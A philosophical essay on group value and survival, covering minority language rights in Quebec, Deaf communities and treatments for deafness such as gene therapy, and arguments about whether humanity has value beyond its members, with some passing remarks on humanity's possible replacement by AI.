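The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka accepts that individuals are what ultimately matter, but still argues for strong minority rights. His argument in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) starts from freedom. To choose how to live, people need options, and they learn what those options are and why they might be worthwhile from the language and history they grow up with. On this view, culture is a context for choice that people need whatever they choose.

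Kymlicka uses an imagined shipwreck to explain why minorities may need extra help. Two ships, one large and one small, run aground on an uninhabited island. The passengers all have the same amount of money, and they divide the island's resources in a fair auction before going ashore. After landing, they discover that the two ships' passengers speak different languages and that their plots are mixed together. The people from the small ship now risk being outvoted and outbid on everything that affects their culture. To live among others who speak their language, they must spend money that the majority can spend on something else. They did not choose this disadvantage, so he thinks fairness requires the majority to make up for it, for example through language rights or self-government.

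Kymlicka also distinguishes the existence of a culture from its character. During the Quiet Revolution of the 1960s, Quebecers turned away from the Catholic Church in large numbers and dropped much of what their parents had regarded as the French Canadian way of life. Kymlicka holds that the culture survived this, because Quebecers still had a French-speaking society in which to make their choices. He would protect that society from outside pressure, but not its old character from its own members' decisions.

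Taylor objects, in a footnote, that Kymlicka's argument may work for people trapped in a culture under pressure but gives no reason to keep the culture going through indefinite future generations. The objection seems correct. A girl born in 2060 will have a context for choice whether she grows up in French or in English. The people who lose out are those caught in the transition, such as an elderly man who cannot follow what his doctor is telling him. Kymlicka's argument justifies protecting people like him, but only for as long as there are any, which may be many decades.

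Jeremy Waldron doubts whether even people alive now need their own culture. *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992) takes its picture of the modern self from the novelist Salman Rushdie, who celebrated mixture and impurity. Waldron argues that people need stories and roles to make sense of their choices, but that these can come from many places at once. A person therefore doesn't necessarily need a single culture, let alone the one he or she was born into. He warns that communities in the real world "do not come ready-packaged", and thinks that people who set out to preserve a culture often pick a favoured version and try to keep it fixed.

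Kymlicka later replied that Waldron's cosmopolitans are less rootless than they seem. Someone in San Francisco who eats Chinese food, listens to Verdi and practises Buddhist meditation probably does all of this in English, among American institutions. This is a good reply about language, because adults can easily adopt another culture's recipes, but few ever become as quick or as funny in a second language as they were in their first. Waldron's view fits their grandchildren better, since the grandchildren will never have known the first language.

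Chandran Kukathas rejects group rights on different grounds. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) he points out that cultural groups form, merge and split constantly, often in response to the law. A group's leaders may want to preserve its identity when ordinary members care more about jobs. He would leave people free to associate on whatever terms they accept, and free to leave, without giving the group any right to continue. Francophones could then found firms and schools that worked only in French, but they could not use the law to make other people's children attend those schools.

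This proposal suits religions better than languages. A state can do without an official church, but it has to run schools and hold trials in some language, and whichever one it picks gains a large advantage. If Quebec's government stopped favouring French, its citizens would still be choosing under pressure from a continent that mostly speaks English. The freedom to leave also means little to a six-year-old. But Kukathas has a strong point about adults. If a group depends on its members' willingness to stay, it is hard to see what complaint it has when they no longer want to.

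### Goods that people can only enjoy together

Denise Réaume thinks individualists overlook goods whose value lies in taking part with others, such as a conversation or a dance. A safe street is different, because each person can enjoy the safety alone even though it takes many people to provide it. In *Individuals, Groups, and Rights to Public Goods* (1988), Réaume called the shared activities participatory goods and argued that no individual can have a right to one, since nobody can enjoy it alone. If there is a right to a living language, then, it must belong to the speakers as a group.

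This is a good reply to Hartney's claim that individuals can hold the rights to shared goods, but it doesn't challenge value individualism itself, because a conversation is good *for* the people who take part in it. In later work Réaume defends what she calls linguistic security, speakers' ability to live in their language without unfair pressure to abandon it. Linguistic security would justify a good deal of help for French but would not guarantee its survival.

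In *Liberalism and the Right to Culture* (1994), the Israeli philosophers Avishai Margalit and Moshe Halbertal defend a right to one's *own* culture, not just to some culture or other. They base this right on identity rather than choice. An ultra-Orthodox Jew in Jerusalem has fewer options in his community than he would in secular Israel, so an argument from freedom gives little reason to protect it. But its way of life is central to who he is, and losing it would harm him terribly even if it made him freer. They conclude that a state must sometimes actively support such communities, including illiberal ones, provided that members can leave.

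This is probably the best answer to Waldron. A sixty-year-old Quebecer may reasonably refuse an equally rich life in English, just as he would refuse to exchange his friends for more interesting ones. But the right protects identities that people already have, so it gives a living francophone a strong claim not to lose his culture but doesn't cover a child not yet conceived, who has no identity to protect.

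### If everybody were happy to assimilate

Imagine that all French-speaking Quebecers switch to English between 2050 and 2150. Schools, courts and employers treat the two languages fairly, the National Assembly repeals Bill 101 after a free vote, and every family that switches is glad to have done so. The last native French speaker in Quebec dies in 2150 among affectionate grandchildren, with whom she has chosen to speak English for years.

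| View | Could it protect French after today's speakers have died? | Would anyone have a claim if everybody happily assimilated? |
|---|---|---|
| Hartney: only individual lives have ultimate value | Only if later people would live worse without it | No, since nobody's life goes worse |
| Kymlicka: culture as a context for choice | Yes, for later speakers whose culture is under pressure | No, since everyone has a secure culture throughout |
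| Waldron: no need for one particular culture | Hardly at all | No |
| Kukathas: freedom of association | Only by leaving later speakers free to associate | No, since they chose to leave |
| Habermas: cultures must convince their members | Yes, by giving later generations a fair chance to take it up | No, since they had the chance and declined |
| Réaume: goods enjoyed only together | Yes, while enough people want to take part | No, since nobody wants to take part |
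| Margalit and Halbertal: a right to one's own culture | Yes, for later people whose identity depends on it | No, since they gave up the identity gladly |
| Taylor: survival as a collective goal | Yes, for as long as the community pursues it | Probably not, since nobody pursues the goal any more |

Several of these views protect any future French speakers there may be, but none clearly implies that there must be some. Taylor comes closest, because he treats continuing the culture as worthwhile for its own sake and not only for the people who enjoy it now. He could say that Quebecers had given up something precious. But he defends a community's right to pursue its survival, and in this case the community no longer wants to pursue it.

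Earlier generations could at most ask the living to consider what they were giving up. Many people devoted their lives to *la survivance* and would be appalled by how it ended. If the dead can have interests, as Card's account of genocide may require, their descendants have defeated some of those interests. But we rarely think such wishes bind people for long. A woman whose great-grandfather hoped that all his descendants would be Catholic does him no wrong by becoming a Buddhist.

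Real assimilation is seldom so painless. Around 900,000 French Canadians moved to the United States between 1840 and 1930, many of them to the mill towns of New England, and most of their descendants now speak only English. Few seem to feel wronged. But Maine required its schools to teach in English from 1919 and kept the rule for half a century, and many parents stopped speaking French to their children to spare them ridicule. The grandchildren's contentment does not make up for what happened to those parents. If the members of a group are happy to see it end, we should still ask how they came to feel that way, especially if someone else stood to gain.

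In the painless case, as in the mountain village, only the corporate conception could easily support a claim. But on that conception, a woman could wrong her community by speaking English to grandchildren who prefer it, which few people would accept.

Showing that a group has value of its own would not be enough to protect it from replacement either. Haksar (1998), in *Collective rights and the value of groups*, distinguishes things that are good in themselves from those that are also ends in themselves. We may not replace an end in itself with something that does not yet exist, even to bring about more good. He suggests that only beings with an irreducible consciousness of their own are ends in themselves, which would include individual people but probably not groups. On this view, French Quebec could be good in itself, and it might still be permissible to let a better culture replace it.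 Likewise, someone who accepted Haksar's distinction could agree that humanity's existence as a group is good in itself and still welcome its gradual replacement by AI, provided the successors were better and nobody sacrificed any individual to make room for them.

However, the assimilation of Quebecers who give up French seems harmless largely because their descendants live good lives in another human culture. If humanity came to an end, there would be no later human beings to live such lives.

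## Deaf communities and treatments that prevent deafness

Unlike French speakers in Quebec, who can pass their language on to their own children, signing communities get most of their new members from outside families, because most deaf children have hearing parents. Doctors can already give many of these children some hearing, and in 2026 the United States approved a treatment that gives a few of them normal hearing. If such treatments became common, a signing community could disappear without anyone dying, moving away or giving up a language they already used.

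### Why many signers see themselves as a minority

Many writers use "deaf" for people who hear little or nothing, and capitalised "Deaf" for members of a signing community. Sign languages have their own vocabulary and grammar, distinct from those of the spoken languages around them. American signers, for example, cannot readily follow British ones. *The Ongoing Challenges of Hearing Loss*, a 2025 medical review, reports more than 300 signed languages, dialects and other systems worldwide, and gives an estimate that over 90 per cent of marriages in the Deaf community are between members.

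In *Defending Deaf Culture*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2005) points out that Deaf people also have their own schools, clubs, sporting competitions and history. He thinks there is no sharp line between a culture and a subculture, but that Deaf people are closer to an ethnic group than most subcultures are. Their history includes a good deal of persecution. In 1880 a congress of teachers in Milan, nearly all of them hearing, voted for teaching deaf children through speech alone, and for much of the next century many schools punished pupils for signing.

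Many Deaf people also deny that deafness is a disability. They blame their disadvantages on a society that hearing people have arranged for themselves. Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, provides some evidence for this. Hereditary deafness was so common there in the nineteenth century that many hearing islanders signed too, and deaf islanders fished, farmed and married much as their neighbours did. But some disadvantages remained, since a deaf fisherman still could not hear a shouted warning. The example is also a problem for defenders of Deaf culture, because deaf islanders who could talk to everyone had little reason to form a community of their own.

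Deaf communities are unusual in how they gain members. About nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, so they usually learn to sign and meet other Deaf people at school or in clubs, if at all. Sparrow thinks being deaf is arguably a condition of full membership, and the status of hearing people who grew up signing with Deaf parents is disputed. To continue, these communities therefore need more children to be deaf, but most of those children's parents would rather they could hear.

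### Cochlear implants and the charge of genocide

A cochlear implant bypasses the damaged part of the ear and stimulates the hearing nerve through an electrode. In 1990 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved implants for children from the age of two. In 1991 the National Association of the Deaf, the main organisation of Deaf Americans, deplored the decision. It called implants in children highly experimental and complained that the FDA had not properly consulted deaf people. Pacific Standard's *Do Deaf Babies Need to Be Fixed?* reports that some activists went further and warned of a plot to destroy their community and its language. The phrase "cultural genocide" became common.

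The charge of genocide fails legally because parents and surgeons who want a child to hear do not intend to destroy a group. Lemkin's original concept fits a little better, since it included attacks on a people's language. The word also had a particular connection to Deaf history, because Nazi Germany forcibly sterilised thousands of Deaf people, about 17,000 by one estimate.

In 2000 the National Association of the Deaf changed its position on cochlear implants. Sparrow notes in *Implants and ethnocide* that its new statement dropped the harsh criticism and stressed that parents should make an informed choice after hearing from deaf people as well as doctors. This change is weak evidence that the threat to Deaf communities had passed, because parents were choosing implants in large numbers anyway, and organisations that kept condemning implants risked losing touch with those families. Sparrow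 adds that the compromise depended partly on the limits of the device, since many children with implants still needed to sign and Deaf organisations could hope to welcome them as members.

By the end of 2019 surgeons had implanted about 737,000 cochlear implants worldwide, including about 65,000 in American children, according to the US government's institute on deafness. The worldwide total has since passed a million. Estimates from the 2010s suggest that more than nine in ten eligible children received implants in Australia and Flanders, but only about half did in the United States. In many poorer countries few families can get one.

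### The first gene therapy for deafness

A child who inherits two faulty copies of a gene called OTOF cannot make otoferlin, a protein that the inner ear needs to pass signals to the hearing nerve. The rest of the ear is intact. Regeneron's treatment, Otarmeni, uses harmless viruses to carry working copies of the gene into the inner ear. The FDA approved it in April 2026, 61 days after Regeneron applied.

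Regeneron's *Otarmeni™ (lunsotogene parvec-cwha) Approved by FDA as First and Only Gene Therapy* (2026) reports that after 24 weeks, 16 of the 20 children in the main trial could hear well enough that they would not normally need an implant. One more reached that level by 48 weeks. Of the 12 children followed for 48 weeks, five had normal hearing and could detect whispers. Zdraví.euro.cz's *Genová terapie* reports that in a separate study of OTOF gene therapy, 90 per cent of the 42 patients improved and about half had normal hearing after two and a half years.

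The trials are small, but children with this condition do not start hearing on their own, so the treatment clearly works for most of them. How long the benefit lasts is less certain. The regulator granted accelerated approval, which it may withdraw if later results do not confirm that hearing lasts and that speech and quality of life improve.

Regeneron provides the drug free in the United States, though families may still have to pay for the surgery. The country had 11 authorised treatment centres by November 2026, and one of them, in Orlando, treated its first patient outside a trial on 27 October, according to WFTV's *Nemours Children’s Hospital offers new gene therapy for child hearing loss* (2026). Parents also face a dilemma about timing, because fitting an implant damages the inner ear and makes gene therapy unlikely to work in that ear later, according to Live Science's *'A landmark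 moment for the field'*.

So far this treatment can hardly affect the size of any Deaf community, because OTOF accounts for only 2 to 8 per cent of inherited deafness that occurs without other symptoms, and for about 50 American newborns a year. A treatment for deafness caused by GJB2, which is much more common, would have a far larger effect. Sensorion is developing one, but nobody yet knows whether it will work. French regulators have authorised a first trial, and the company hopes to treat the first patient in early 2027, according to The Hearing Review's *Sensorion Receives French Regulatory Approval to Initiate HearConnex Gene Therapy Trial* (2026).

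### Sparrow's defence of Deaf culture

Long before there was any prospect of a perfect cure, Sparrow distinguished existing implants from an imaginary "bionic ear" that gives a child flawless hearing. With existing implants, a child may hear too little to master speech and, if her parents have kept her from signing so that she practises speaking, may have no fluent language at all. This risk is a strong objection to bad implants and bad teaching, but the objection gets weaker as the devices improve.

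Parents deciding whether to give their child a bionic ear are only choosing which culture the child will grow up in. If culture matters because it provides options, as Kymlicka holds, the hearing world is a much better choice because it is so much larger. On this view, Sparrow says, withholding a bionic ear might even be a form of child abuse. He prefers the view that people judge options by the standards of their own culture. A Deaf mother may then reasonably believe that her son will find more that is worth doing among signers, but hearing parents may just as reasonably believe the opposite, so Sparrow would let each couple decide. He accepts that nearly all hearing parents would choose the bionic ear and that Deaf culture would eventually die out as a result.

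Sparrow therefore objects to governments funding research to develop a bionic ear. Developing one threatens to destroy Deaf culture, while hearing culture faces no danger if nobody does. He thinks a government with citizens from several cultures should be very reluctant to help destroy one of them, and that by funding this research it tells Deaf people their way of life has no value. Hearing parents would lose something if the research stopped, but he thinks people have a weaker claim to have the state develop a technology than to use one without state interference. He presents this as an initial case against funding, which other considerations might outweigh.

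Sparrow's argument rests mostly on what living Deaf people want, including their wish for their community to continue. He also suggests that the state might weigh the interests of the culture itself, without reducing them to those of its members, which is close to the corporate conception. This helps his case because a small Deaf community might then count for as much as a large one, but he says little to persuade anyone who doubts that cultures have interests.

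The appeal to neutrality is not very convincing, because a government that turns down useful medical research to preserve a culture has also taken a side. In considering the case for funding, Sparrow weighs Deaf people against hearing parents and one culture against another, but he pays little attention to future deaf children. Some of them would have wanted to hear, and they would live with the government's decision all their lives.

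In *Implants and ethnocide*, Sparrow imagines a government that gives every child of a persecuted minority a Babel fish, the creature in Douglas Adams's comic novels that translates any language for whoever puts it in their ear. The children do better at school and at work, but fewer of them use their parents' language as adults, and within a few generations hardly anyone speaks it. The minority's elders might well feel that the government had attacked their people, even if no individual was worse off. Sparrow believes the world is poorer whenever a culture disappears, but finds it much harder to say whether this can justify giving up policies that benefit individuals.

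He admits that the comparison is imperfect. Deafness, unlike speaking a minority language, is arguably a medical problem, and real implants are much less reliable than Babel fish. The biggest difference seems to be that a Babel fish draws children away from their parents' culture, while an implant usually lets a child share it.

### The child's future

Neil Levy (2007) bases his reply on this difference in *Must Publicly Funded Research Be Culturally Neutral?* He argues that parents have a stronger claim than anyone else to decide which culture their child belongs to. A hearing couple may become partly estranged from a son who grows up in a signing community, so their wish for him to hear should count for more than the community's wish to continue. Governments that refuse to fund the research deny such parents the means of sharing their lives with their children.

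The same argument would seem to protect Deaf parents who want a deaf child, and a real case tested it in 2002. An American lesbian couple, both deaf, had chosen a deaf sperm donor to make it more likely that their children would be deaf. Levy thinks they made a mistake, because a child has a right to an open future, with a good range of different lives to choose from. Some of the disadvantages of deafness come from discrimination, but he doubts that all of them do. In *Deafness, culture, and choice*, his comment on the case, he argues that the couple did not need a deaf child to share their culture, because a hearing child of signing parents learns sign as a first language and also learns to speak, so she can belong to both the deaf and hearing communities.

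This is a strong argument about an individual child. Sparrow replies that someone who tries to belong to two cultures is strictly a full member of neither, but that seems too pessimistic, since many people grow up comfortable in two. The bilingual child Levy describes does less to save the community. If she marries a hearing man who does not sign, her children will probably speak rather than sign at home. If Deaf people do not accept her as one of them, the language may outlast the group, but only for a while.

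Levy is less clear about how bad deafness is. In 2002 he called it a real but not especially severe limitation and asked for compassion towards the couple. By 2007 he thought it narrowed a child's future too much for parents to have a right to choose it. According to *Is it ever morally permissible to select for deafness in one's child?*, the philosopher Rachel Cooper concludes that deafness may be bad for some deaf people and not for others. In *Are attempts to have impaired children justifiable?*, Anstey would stop couples from selecting for or against deafness.

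Even if hearing is better for most children, that doesn't mean the state should force treatment on them. Ouellette's *Hearing the Deaf* describes the case of Lee Larson, a Deaf mother in Michigan whose sons, aged two and three, were also deaf. In 2002 officials asked a court to order implants for the boys while they were in foster care. The judge refused, although she thought implants would be good for them. *Hearing Parents' Voices*, an article about parents who decline implants, argues that growing up deaf may not be harmful enough to justify surgery against the wishes of loving parents.

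Levy says that the end of Deaf culture would be "in some ways sad" but not tragic, because the children who might have joined it would have more opportunities elsewhere. A post on the BMJ's medical ethics blog more bluntly denies that any culture has intrinsic value, and compares cultures to species, some of which survive and some of which don't. Both replies leave out the people who are already Deaf. A woman of fifty who has signed all her life gains nothing when other people's children have more opportunities, and she may have fewer and fewer people to talk to as she ages.

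### What the disability convention protects

Article 30(4) of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities entitles disabled people, on an equal basis with others, to "recognition and support of their specific cultural and linguistic identity", including sign languages and deaf culture. Under Article 24, schools should make it easier to learn sign language and promote the linguistic identity of the deaf community. Nearly every country has joined the treaty, but the United States has signed it without ratifying it.

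These articles give Deaf people good grounds to demand interpreters, teaching in sign language and official recognition of sign languages. But the right in Article 30(4) belongs to persons with disabilities, so it looks more like a right that members enjoy together than a right of the community itself. It also protects an identity that somebody already has. Under the treaty, states should also respect the right of children with disabilities to preserve their identities, but a deaf newborn with hearing parents does not yet have a Deaf identity.

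The convention does not guarantee the community new members or forbid treatment. Article 25 even requires states to provide early identification and intervention where appropriate. The protection is also somewhat ironic, because Deaf people must rely on a treaty about disability, a description many of them reject.

### When many permissible choices end a group

Suppose a country has 1,000 deaf children a year, 900 with hearing parents and 100 with Deaf parents, and a perfect treatment becomes available. If 95 per cent of the hearing parents choose it and none of the Deaf parents do, 145 children a year still grow up deaf. Most of the Deaf schools close. Some Deaf parents worry that a deaf child would be lonely, and if half of all Deaf parents choose treatment, the number falls to 95. The next generation also has fewer Deaf parents. Real communities are smaller to begin with, because many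 deaf children never learn to sign, and real treatments don't work for everybody, but each fall in numbers would still lead to further falls in much the same way.

In the Tuvalu example, most of the hundred families wanted their island community to last, so a vote might have saved it. A vote would not help Deaf communities, because hearing parents get what they want for their children and would heavily outvote Deaf people. Deaf people take no part in most of the decisions that end their community.

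Acts that are each permissible can together wrong someone. One driver's exhaust hurts nobody, but a million drivers can make a city's air dangerous, and people with asthma may fairly demand that the government act. Their demand is fair because they already have a claim to breathable air. A community's claim to other people's children is much less clear. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and relied on converts and orphans to replace those who died. Only a handful are left, in Maine. It would be odd to say that everyone who decided against joining had helped to wrong them.

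A deaf baby cannot decide whether to join the Deaf community, so someone has to decide for her. If anything, this weakens the community's claim against her parents. They owe her a careful decision about her own life, and it would be wrong to keep her deaf mainly so that a school for deaf children could stay open. Most of the parents who would bear the burden of sustaining the community do not belong to it, and they owe it no more than other people do.

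The companies and researchers who develop treatments are in a slightly different position, because they make the choice possible for everyone at once. Still, a claim that they must not develop a treatment is in effect a claim that future children should stay deaf for the community's benefit. Deaf people can reasonably make smaller requests of them, such as accurate information about failures and side effects, and publicity that doesn't portray a signing childhood as a disaster. Regeneron's announcement quotes the director of a parents' organisation, who says families deserve balanced information. Public funders could also pay for sign-language teaching alongside medical research, which would address part of Sparrow's complaint about disrespect.

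The community's best claim is against unequal pressure and neglect. American hospitals test almost all babies for hearing loss, usually before they go home, so hearing parents often learn about deafness from doctors before they have met a Deaf adult. If the alternative to treatment is a distant school and too few interpreters, the parents' choice of treatment is weak evidence of what they would have chosen under fairer conditions. Some clinicians have also advised parents not to sign with a child who has an implant. In Pacific Standard's *When Deafness Is Medicalized*, the Deaf philosopher Teresa Blankmeyer Burke calls depriving a child of language a serious moral harm, and she thinks partial access is harmful too.

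Better treatments could make the neglect worse. Sparrow mentions an argument by the lawyer Bonnie Tucker that once implants are available, deafness becomes an "elective disability" and society has less obligation to support people who decline them. A government that cut services for this reason would push parents towards treatment and then regard their decision as a free choice. It would also fail people whom treatment cannot help. Four of the 20 children in the Otarmeni trial had not reached the target level of hearing after 24 weeks, though one of them did later.

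All these complaints are compatible with the collective conception, since they rest on what deaf children and adults need. Meeting them would require governments to spend money on a shrinking community, possibly more per person as it shrinks. Even if parents had good information, sign language was easy to learn and Deaf schools were excellent, most hearing parents would probably still choose a perfect treatment. The community might then end without anyone having broken a duty to it. Similarly, people could object if governments or AI companies let human schools, workplaces and family life decay until replacement looked attractive, even if they had no complaint against couples who chose to have few children.

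### Where the comparison with humanity breaks down

A doctor who treats a deaf girl does it for her sake, and she probably has more options in life as a result. Replacing humanity with AI would not improve any child's life in this way. People would have fewer children, and AIs would take the places those children might have had. Choosing between embryos is a closer parallel. *Reasons and Reproduction* distinguishes selecting a deaf embryo from refusing treatment for a deaf child. The same distinction applies when parents select a hearing embryo, because they have a different child instead of curing the one who would have been deaf. But the child they have is still human and grows up in their family.

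Treated children also remain in a human society that existed before them and does not depend on the Deaf community. They can learn to sign as adults, and some may have deaf children of their own. Levy's reply depends largely on the good lives they can lead in that society. Quebecers who switch to English likewise still have a wider society to live in, whereas human extinction would leave no human society at all.

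Humanity's claim looks weaker than a Deaf community's in one respect. Hearing people make most of the choices that could end a Deaf community, so Deaf people can object that outsiders decided their future. Human beings would be choosing the end of their own group, so they could make the same objection only if a few people, or the AI systems themselves, had decided for everyone else.

New deaf communities can also form. In Nicaragua around 1980, new schools brought together hundreds of deaf children who had grown up without a shared language, and within a few years the children had created one that did not descend from any older sign language. As long as some children are deaf and can meet one another, another such community could form, though it would not bring back those that had already disappeared.

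## A last generation by choice: does humanity have value beyond its members?

Some Deaf people, Quebecers and Tuvaluans want their communities to last, and other human beings will carry on whatever becomes of those communities. In *Causing Death and Saving Lives* (1977), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a case that differs in both respects. A drug makes people infertile but so happy that they do not mind being childless, and Glover asks whether it would be wrong for everyone alive to take it and become the last generation.

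Suppose everybody understands the drug and takes it willingly, and machines care for the last people in their old age. As in humanity's gradual replacement, nobody dies early and there are no unborn children to complain. Glover still thought ending the human race would be about the worst thing people could do, because he believed it was good in itself for some people with worthwhile lives to exist in the future.

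Some of the unease may be about the drug, since happiness from a pill can seem deceptive. We can leave the drug out by supposing that people everywhere gradually lose interest in having children and are happier for it. If the end of humanity still seems a great loss, the objection has to rest on something other than how well present people's lives go.

### Why more happy lives are not the answer

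In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick rejects the obvious explanation, that the last generation prevents an enormous number of happy lives. He shares the common belief that we have reason to make people happy but no comparable reason to create people who would be happy. A couple who decide not to have a daughter who would have been happy have let nobody down. On Frick's view, our reasons to care about someone's happiness depend on that person existing at some time, so the happiness of people who never exist cannot count against the drug.

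This belief has a well-known difficulty, which the philosopher John Broome calls greediness. A policy might leave everyone alive slightly worse off but also lead to a million extra happy people. If adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse, that neutrality can seem to swallow up the harm, so that the policy as a whole does not make the world worse. Frick discusses the problem at length but does not give up the belief.

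Counting happy lives also implies, strangely, that it would be no worse for many trillions of people to live all at once and then die out than for the same number to live over a much longer period, as Elizabeth Finneron-Burns describes in *'Humanity'*. Frick wants a reason to keep humanity going that is not also a reason to crowd more people into the present. Owen Clifton, in an abstract published by Queen's University, adds that it would be terrible to lose a utopian future but not a dystopian one, even though a large enough dystopia might contain more total happiness.

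Even if the argument worked, it would not favour human beings in particular, because happy machines, if they are possible, could produce the same total happiness.

### Frick's argument from final value

Frick bases his own argument on humanity's final value, the value it has for its own sake. James Fanciullo notes in *Why prevent human extinction?* that several theorists have recently appealed to such values as well as to the welfare of future people. Frick's version has roughly four steps.

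1. Humanity has final value.
2. People can respond properly to something's final value by cherishing and protecting it, without wanting more things of the same kind.
3. If we value something in this way, we have some reason to want it to last.
4. So we have reason to want humanity to last, provided that it flourishes.

Frick assumes the first step without trying to prove it. He points to what is special about human beings, including language, rational thought, a sense of history and the ability to respond to moral reasons. He also relies on things that many people value for their own sake, such as endangered species, languages and cultures. A linguist may think it would be a loss if a language with three elderly speakers disappeared, even if the speakers' grandchildren are content with Spanish. She can think this without wanting anyone to invent new languages to raise the total.

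The third step owes a good deal to the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler. In a 2007 essay on immigration and culture, he asked what it could mean to value things and yet see no reason of any kind to preserve them. Someone who claims to love a forest but doesn't care at all whether it is still there next year probably does not love it. Valuing the forest seems to involve seeing some reason to preserve it, though this leaves open how much we should give up to do so.

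The models are open to dispute. Value individualists deny that a language has any value beyond what it does for people, as the debate over Quebec showed. In *A good exit*, Toby Handfield suggests that we may regret the death of a language because our own lives are poorer in a world with fewer languages. If that explains the linguist's feeling, the feeling doesn't support Frick. Frick can fairly answer that Glover's case doesn't depend on the analogy, since nobody's life there is poorer and many people still think that something is lost. But the first step of his argument then relies mostly on our reaction to an extraordinary case, and people's reactions differ.

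Another difficulty is that the capacities Frick lists, such as composing music and keeping promises, belong to individuals. An individualist can agree that every person with these capacities matters for her own sake but deny that humanity has any additional value. Respect for existing people would then give no reason to create more of them.

### What has to survive

Frick says that cherishing something does not commit us to wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns argues that there can only be one humanity, so this remark makes sense only if it is about individual humans. But if we can respect the value of humans without creating any more, she argues, we can respect it while humanity dies out. Frick has told her that he does not intend this conclusion.

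She compares two things people might want to preserve. The Great Sphinx of Giza can last without anyone building another sphinx, but a forest's trees die, so anyone who wants to keep the forest must let new trees grow. Humanity is like the forest. To cherish it, people must want there to be some future humans, though how many is as unclear as how many trees make a forest.

The forest comparison seems to help Frick more than it harms him. A forester has reason to replace dying trees without having reason to plant the neighbouring fields, and Frick wants the same distinction between prolonging humanity and enlarging it. The comparison also explains how humanity's survival could matter even though no particular couple has to have a child, since one tree more or less makes no difference to whether the forest survives. But it works only if humanity is something over and above the people who make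 it up at any one time, and Frick needs to say what that is.

Finneron-Burns doubts that humanity's value lies simply in the biological species. In one of her examples, a "Stupid Virus" spreads around the world and takes away people's ability to reason. They still belong to *Homo sapiens*, but can no longer use complex language, make art or do science. In another, a catastrophe leaves a few survivors who can feed themselves but never rebuild a population. In a third, everyone lives a wretched life. Frick adds the case of successive generations who each start from nothing, unaware that anybody lived before them. Most people who worry about extinction would not be relieved to hear that the species had survived in any of these ways.

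Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She includes the body because, if reason and culture were all that mattered, humanity might continue without human beings. On her definition, replacement by AI counts as humanity's extinction, however gifted the AI is.

She admits that anyone who wants to include human bodies has to explain why they matter. She suggests borrowing Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. Which species writes the symphonies may not matter from the point of view of the universe, but it matters to us because we feel a kinship with our own kind. This explains why many people dislike the idea of AI succession. It gives humanity less protection in Glover's case, because a value of this kind seems to depend on some of us still caring, and a contented last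 generation may not feel the kinship strongly or may not mind that it ends with them.

### Rhinos and jazz

James Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, accepts that it may be good for the world to contain rhinos, or jazz, but denies that the world must therefore be better the longer it contains them. Few people think that the world would improve if rhinos lived on every continent, and from a timeless point of view, spreading them across more centuries looks much like spreading them across more land. Likewise, it is good that human beings have existed, but it is hard to see why it should matter from that point of view whether they last until 2500 or 25000.

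Lenman rejects the objection that humanity would be dying young, because he thinks a human life has a natural shape and the history of the species does not. Our own time will look like humanity's childhood if the species lasts for countless millennia, and like its old age if it ends tomorrow, but nothing about the species makes either description right in advance.

Handfield tests the value of a long history with two imaginary human species. One has the population of New York City and dies out fairly soon. The other has the population of Swindon, a town in England, and lasts many times as long. The same number of people live in each in total, and their lives are equally good. Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer history. He also points out that people can only choose between an earlier extinction and a later one, because the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable and the universe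 will eventually run out of usable energy.

Frick's best reply is that nobody cherishes anything from a timeless point of view. A ranger who has spent thirty years protecting a herd of rhinos wants *these* animals to have descendants. It would be little comfort to her that the history of the universe already contains a great many years of rhino life. On this account, we have reason to preserve humanity because we are in the middle of its history and have something valuable in our care. We can have that reason even if it doesn't show up when we compare whole histories from outside.

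That reply seems to answer Lenman's examples, and it makes Handfield's comparison less damaging, because choosing between two finished histories differs from deciding whether to let an existing one end. But if the reason to preserve humanity exists only for people who have humanity in their care, it starts to look less like a value that humanity has independently of us and more like a fact about our relation to it. The inevitability of extinction doesn't matter much, since everyone's death is inevitable too and people still reasonably care when they die.

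### Until something better comes along

So far the alternative to humanity has been nothing. When the alternative is a successor that might be better, Frick's argument needs support from the work of the political philosopher G. A. Cohen. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something of greater value. We can sensibly say that we will value a new car until something better comes along, but not that we will *cherish* it until then. For example, someone who promises to cherish a friend until a better one comes along misunderstands friendship.

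Cohen argues that people who care only about the amount of value in the world never have reason to regret the destruction of a valuable thing in itself. They can regret only that nothing as good replaced it. If a museum melts down a fine statue to make a slightly better one, such people should be pleased. Cohen thinks the museum has mistreated the statue by regarding it as only a container for beauty. So if some things are worth cherishing, and cherishing them includes regretting their loss in itself, then we are right to prefer them to somewhat better replacements.

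Someone who values humanity only for its science and art should be satisfied with a machine civilisation that has better science and art. But if humanity is worth cherishing, the quality of the successor does not settle whether replacement is acceptable. Haksar's distinction might allow us to exchange a group that is merely good in itself for a better one, but Cohen would say that even then we have some reason to refuse.

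It is unclear how strong this reason is. *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, stresses that Cohen's bias is not absolute. *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes his refusal to say how much weight it has against other considerations. A small improvement would not justify replacing humanity, but his paper does not rule out that a large one would.

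Some critics also doubt that the bias exists in the general form Cohen gives it. Reuben Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who want to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting an object's history as part of its value. A new statue has no history, so it is less valuable than it looks. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) likewise concludes that our judgments about Cohen's own cases do not favour his thesis over more ordinary theories of value, though it offers another case that might. On this approach, humanity's long history would count in its favour, but a valuable enough successor could make up for the loss of humanity.

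Jacob Nebel's objections are more troublesome. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), he observes that a sandcastle can be valuable for its own sake, yet nobody has reason to preserve it for as long as possible. Similarly, nobody has reason to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. He also points out that Cohen's principle protects whatever exists now. If an Oxford college turned itself into a Christian rock label and still had some value, the principle would give us a reason to keep the label but no reason to bring the college back.

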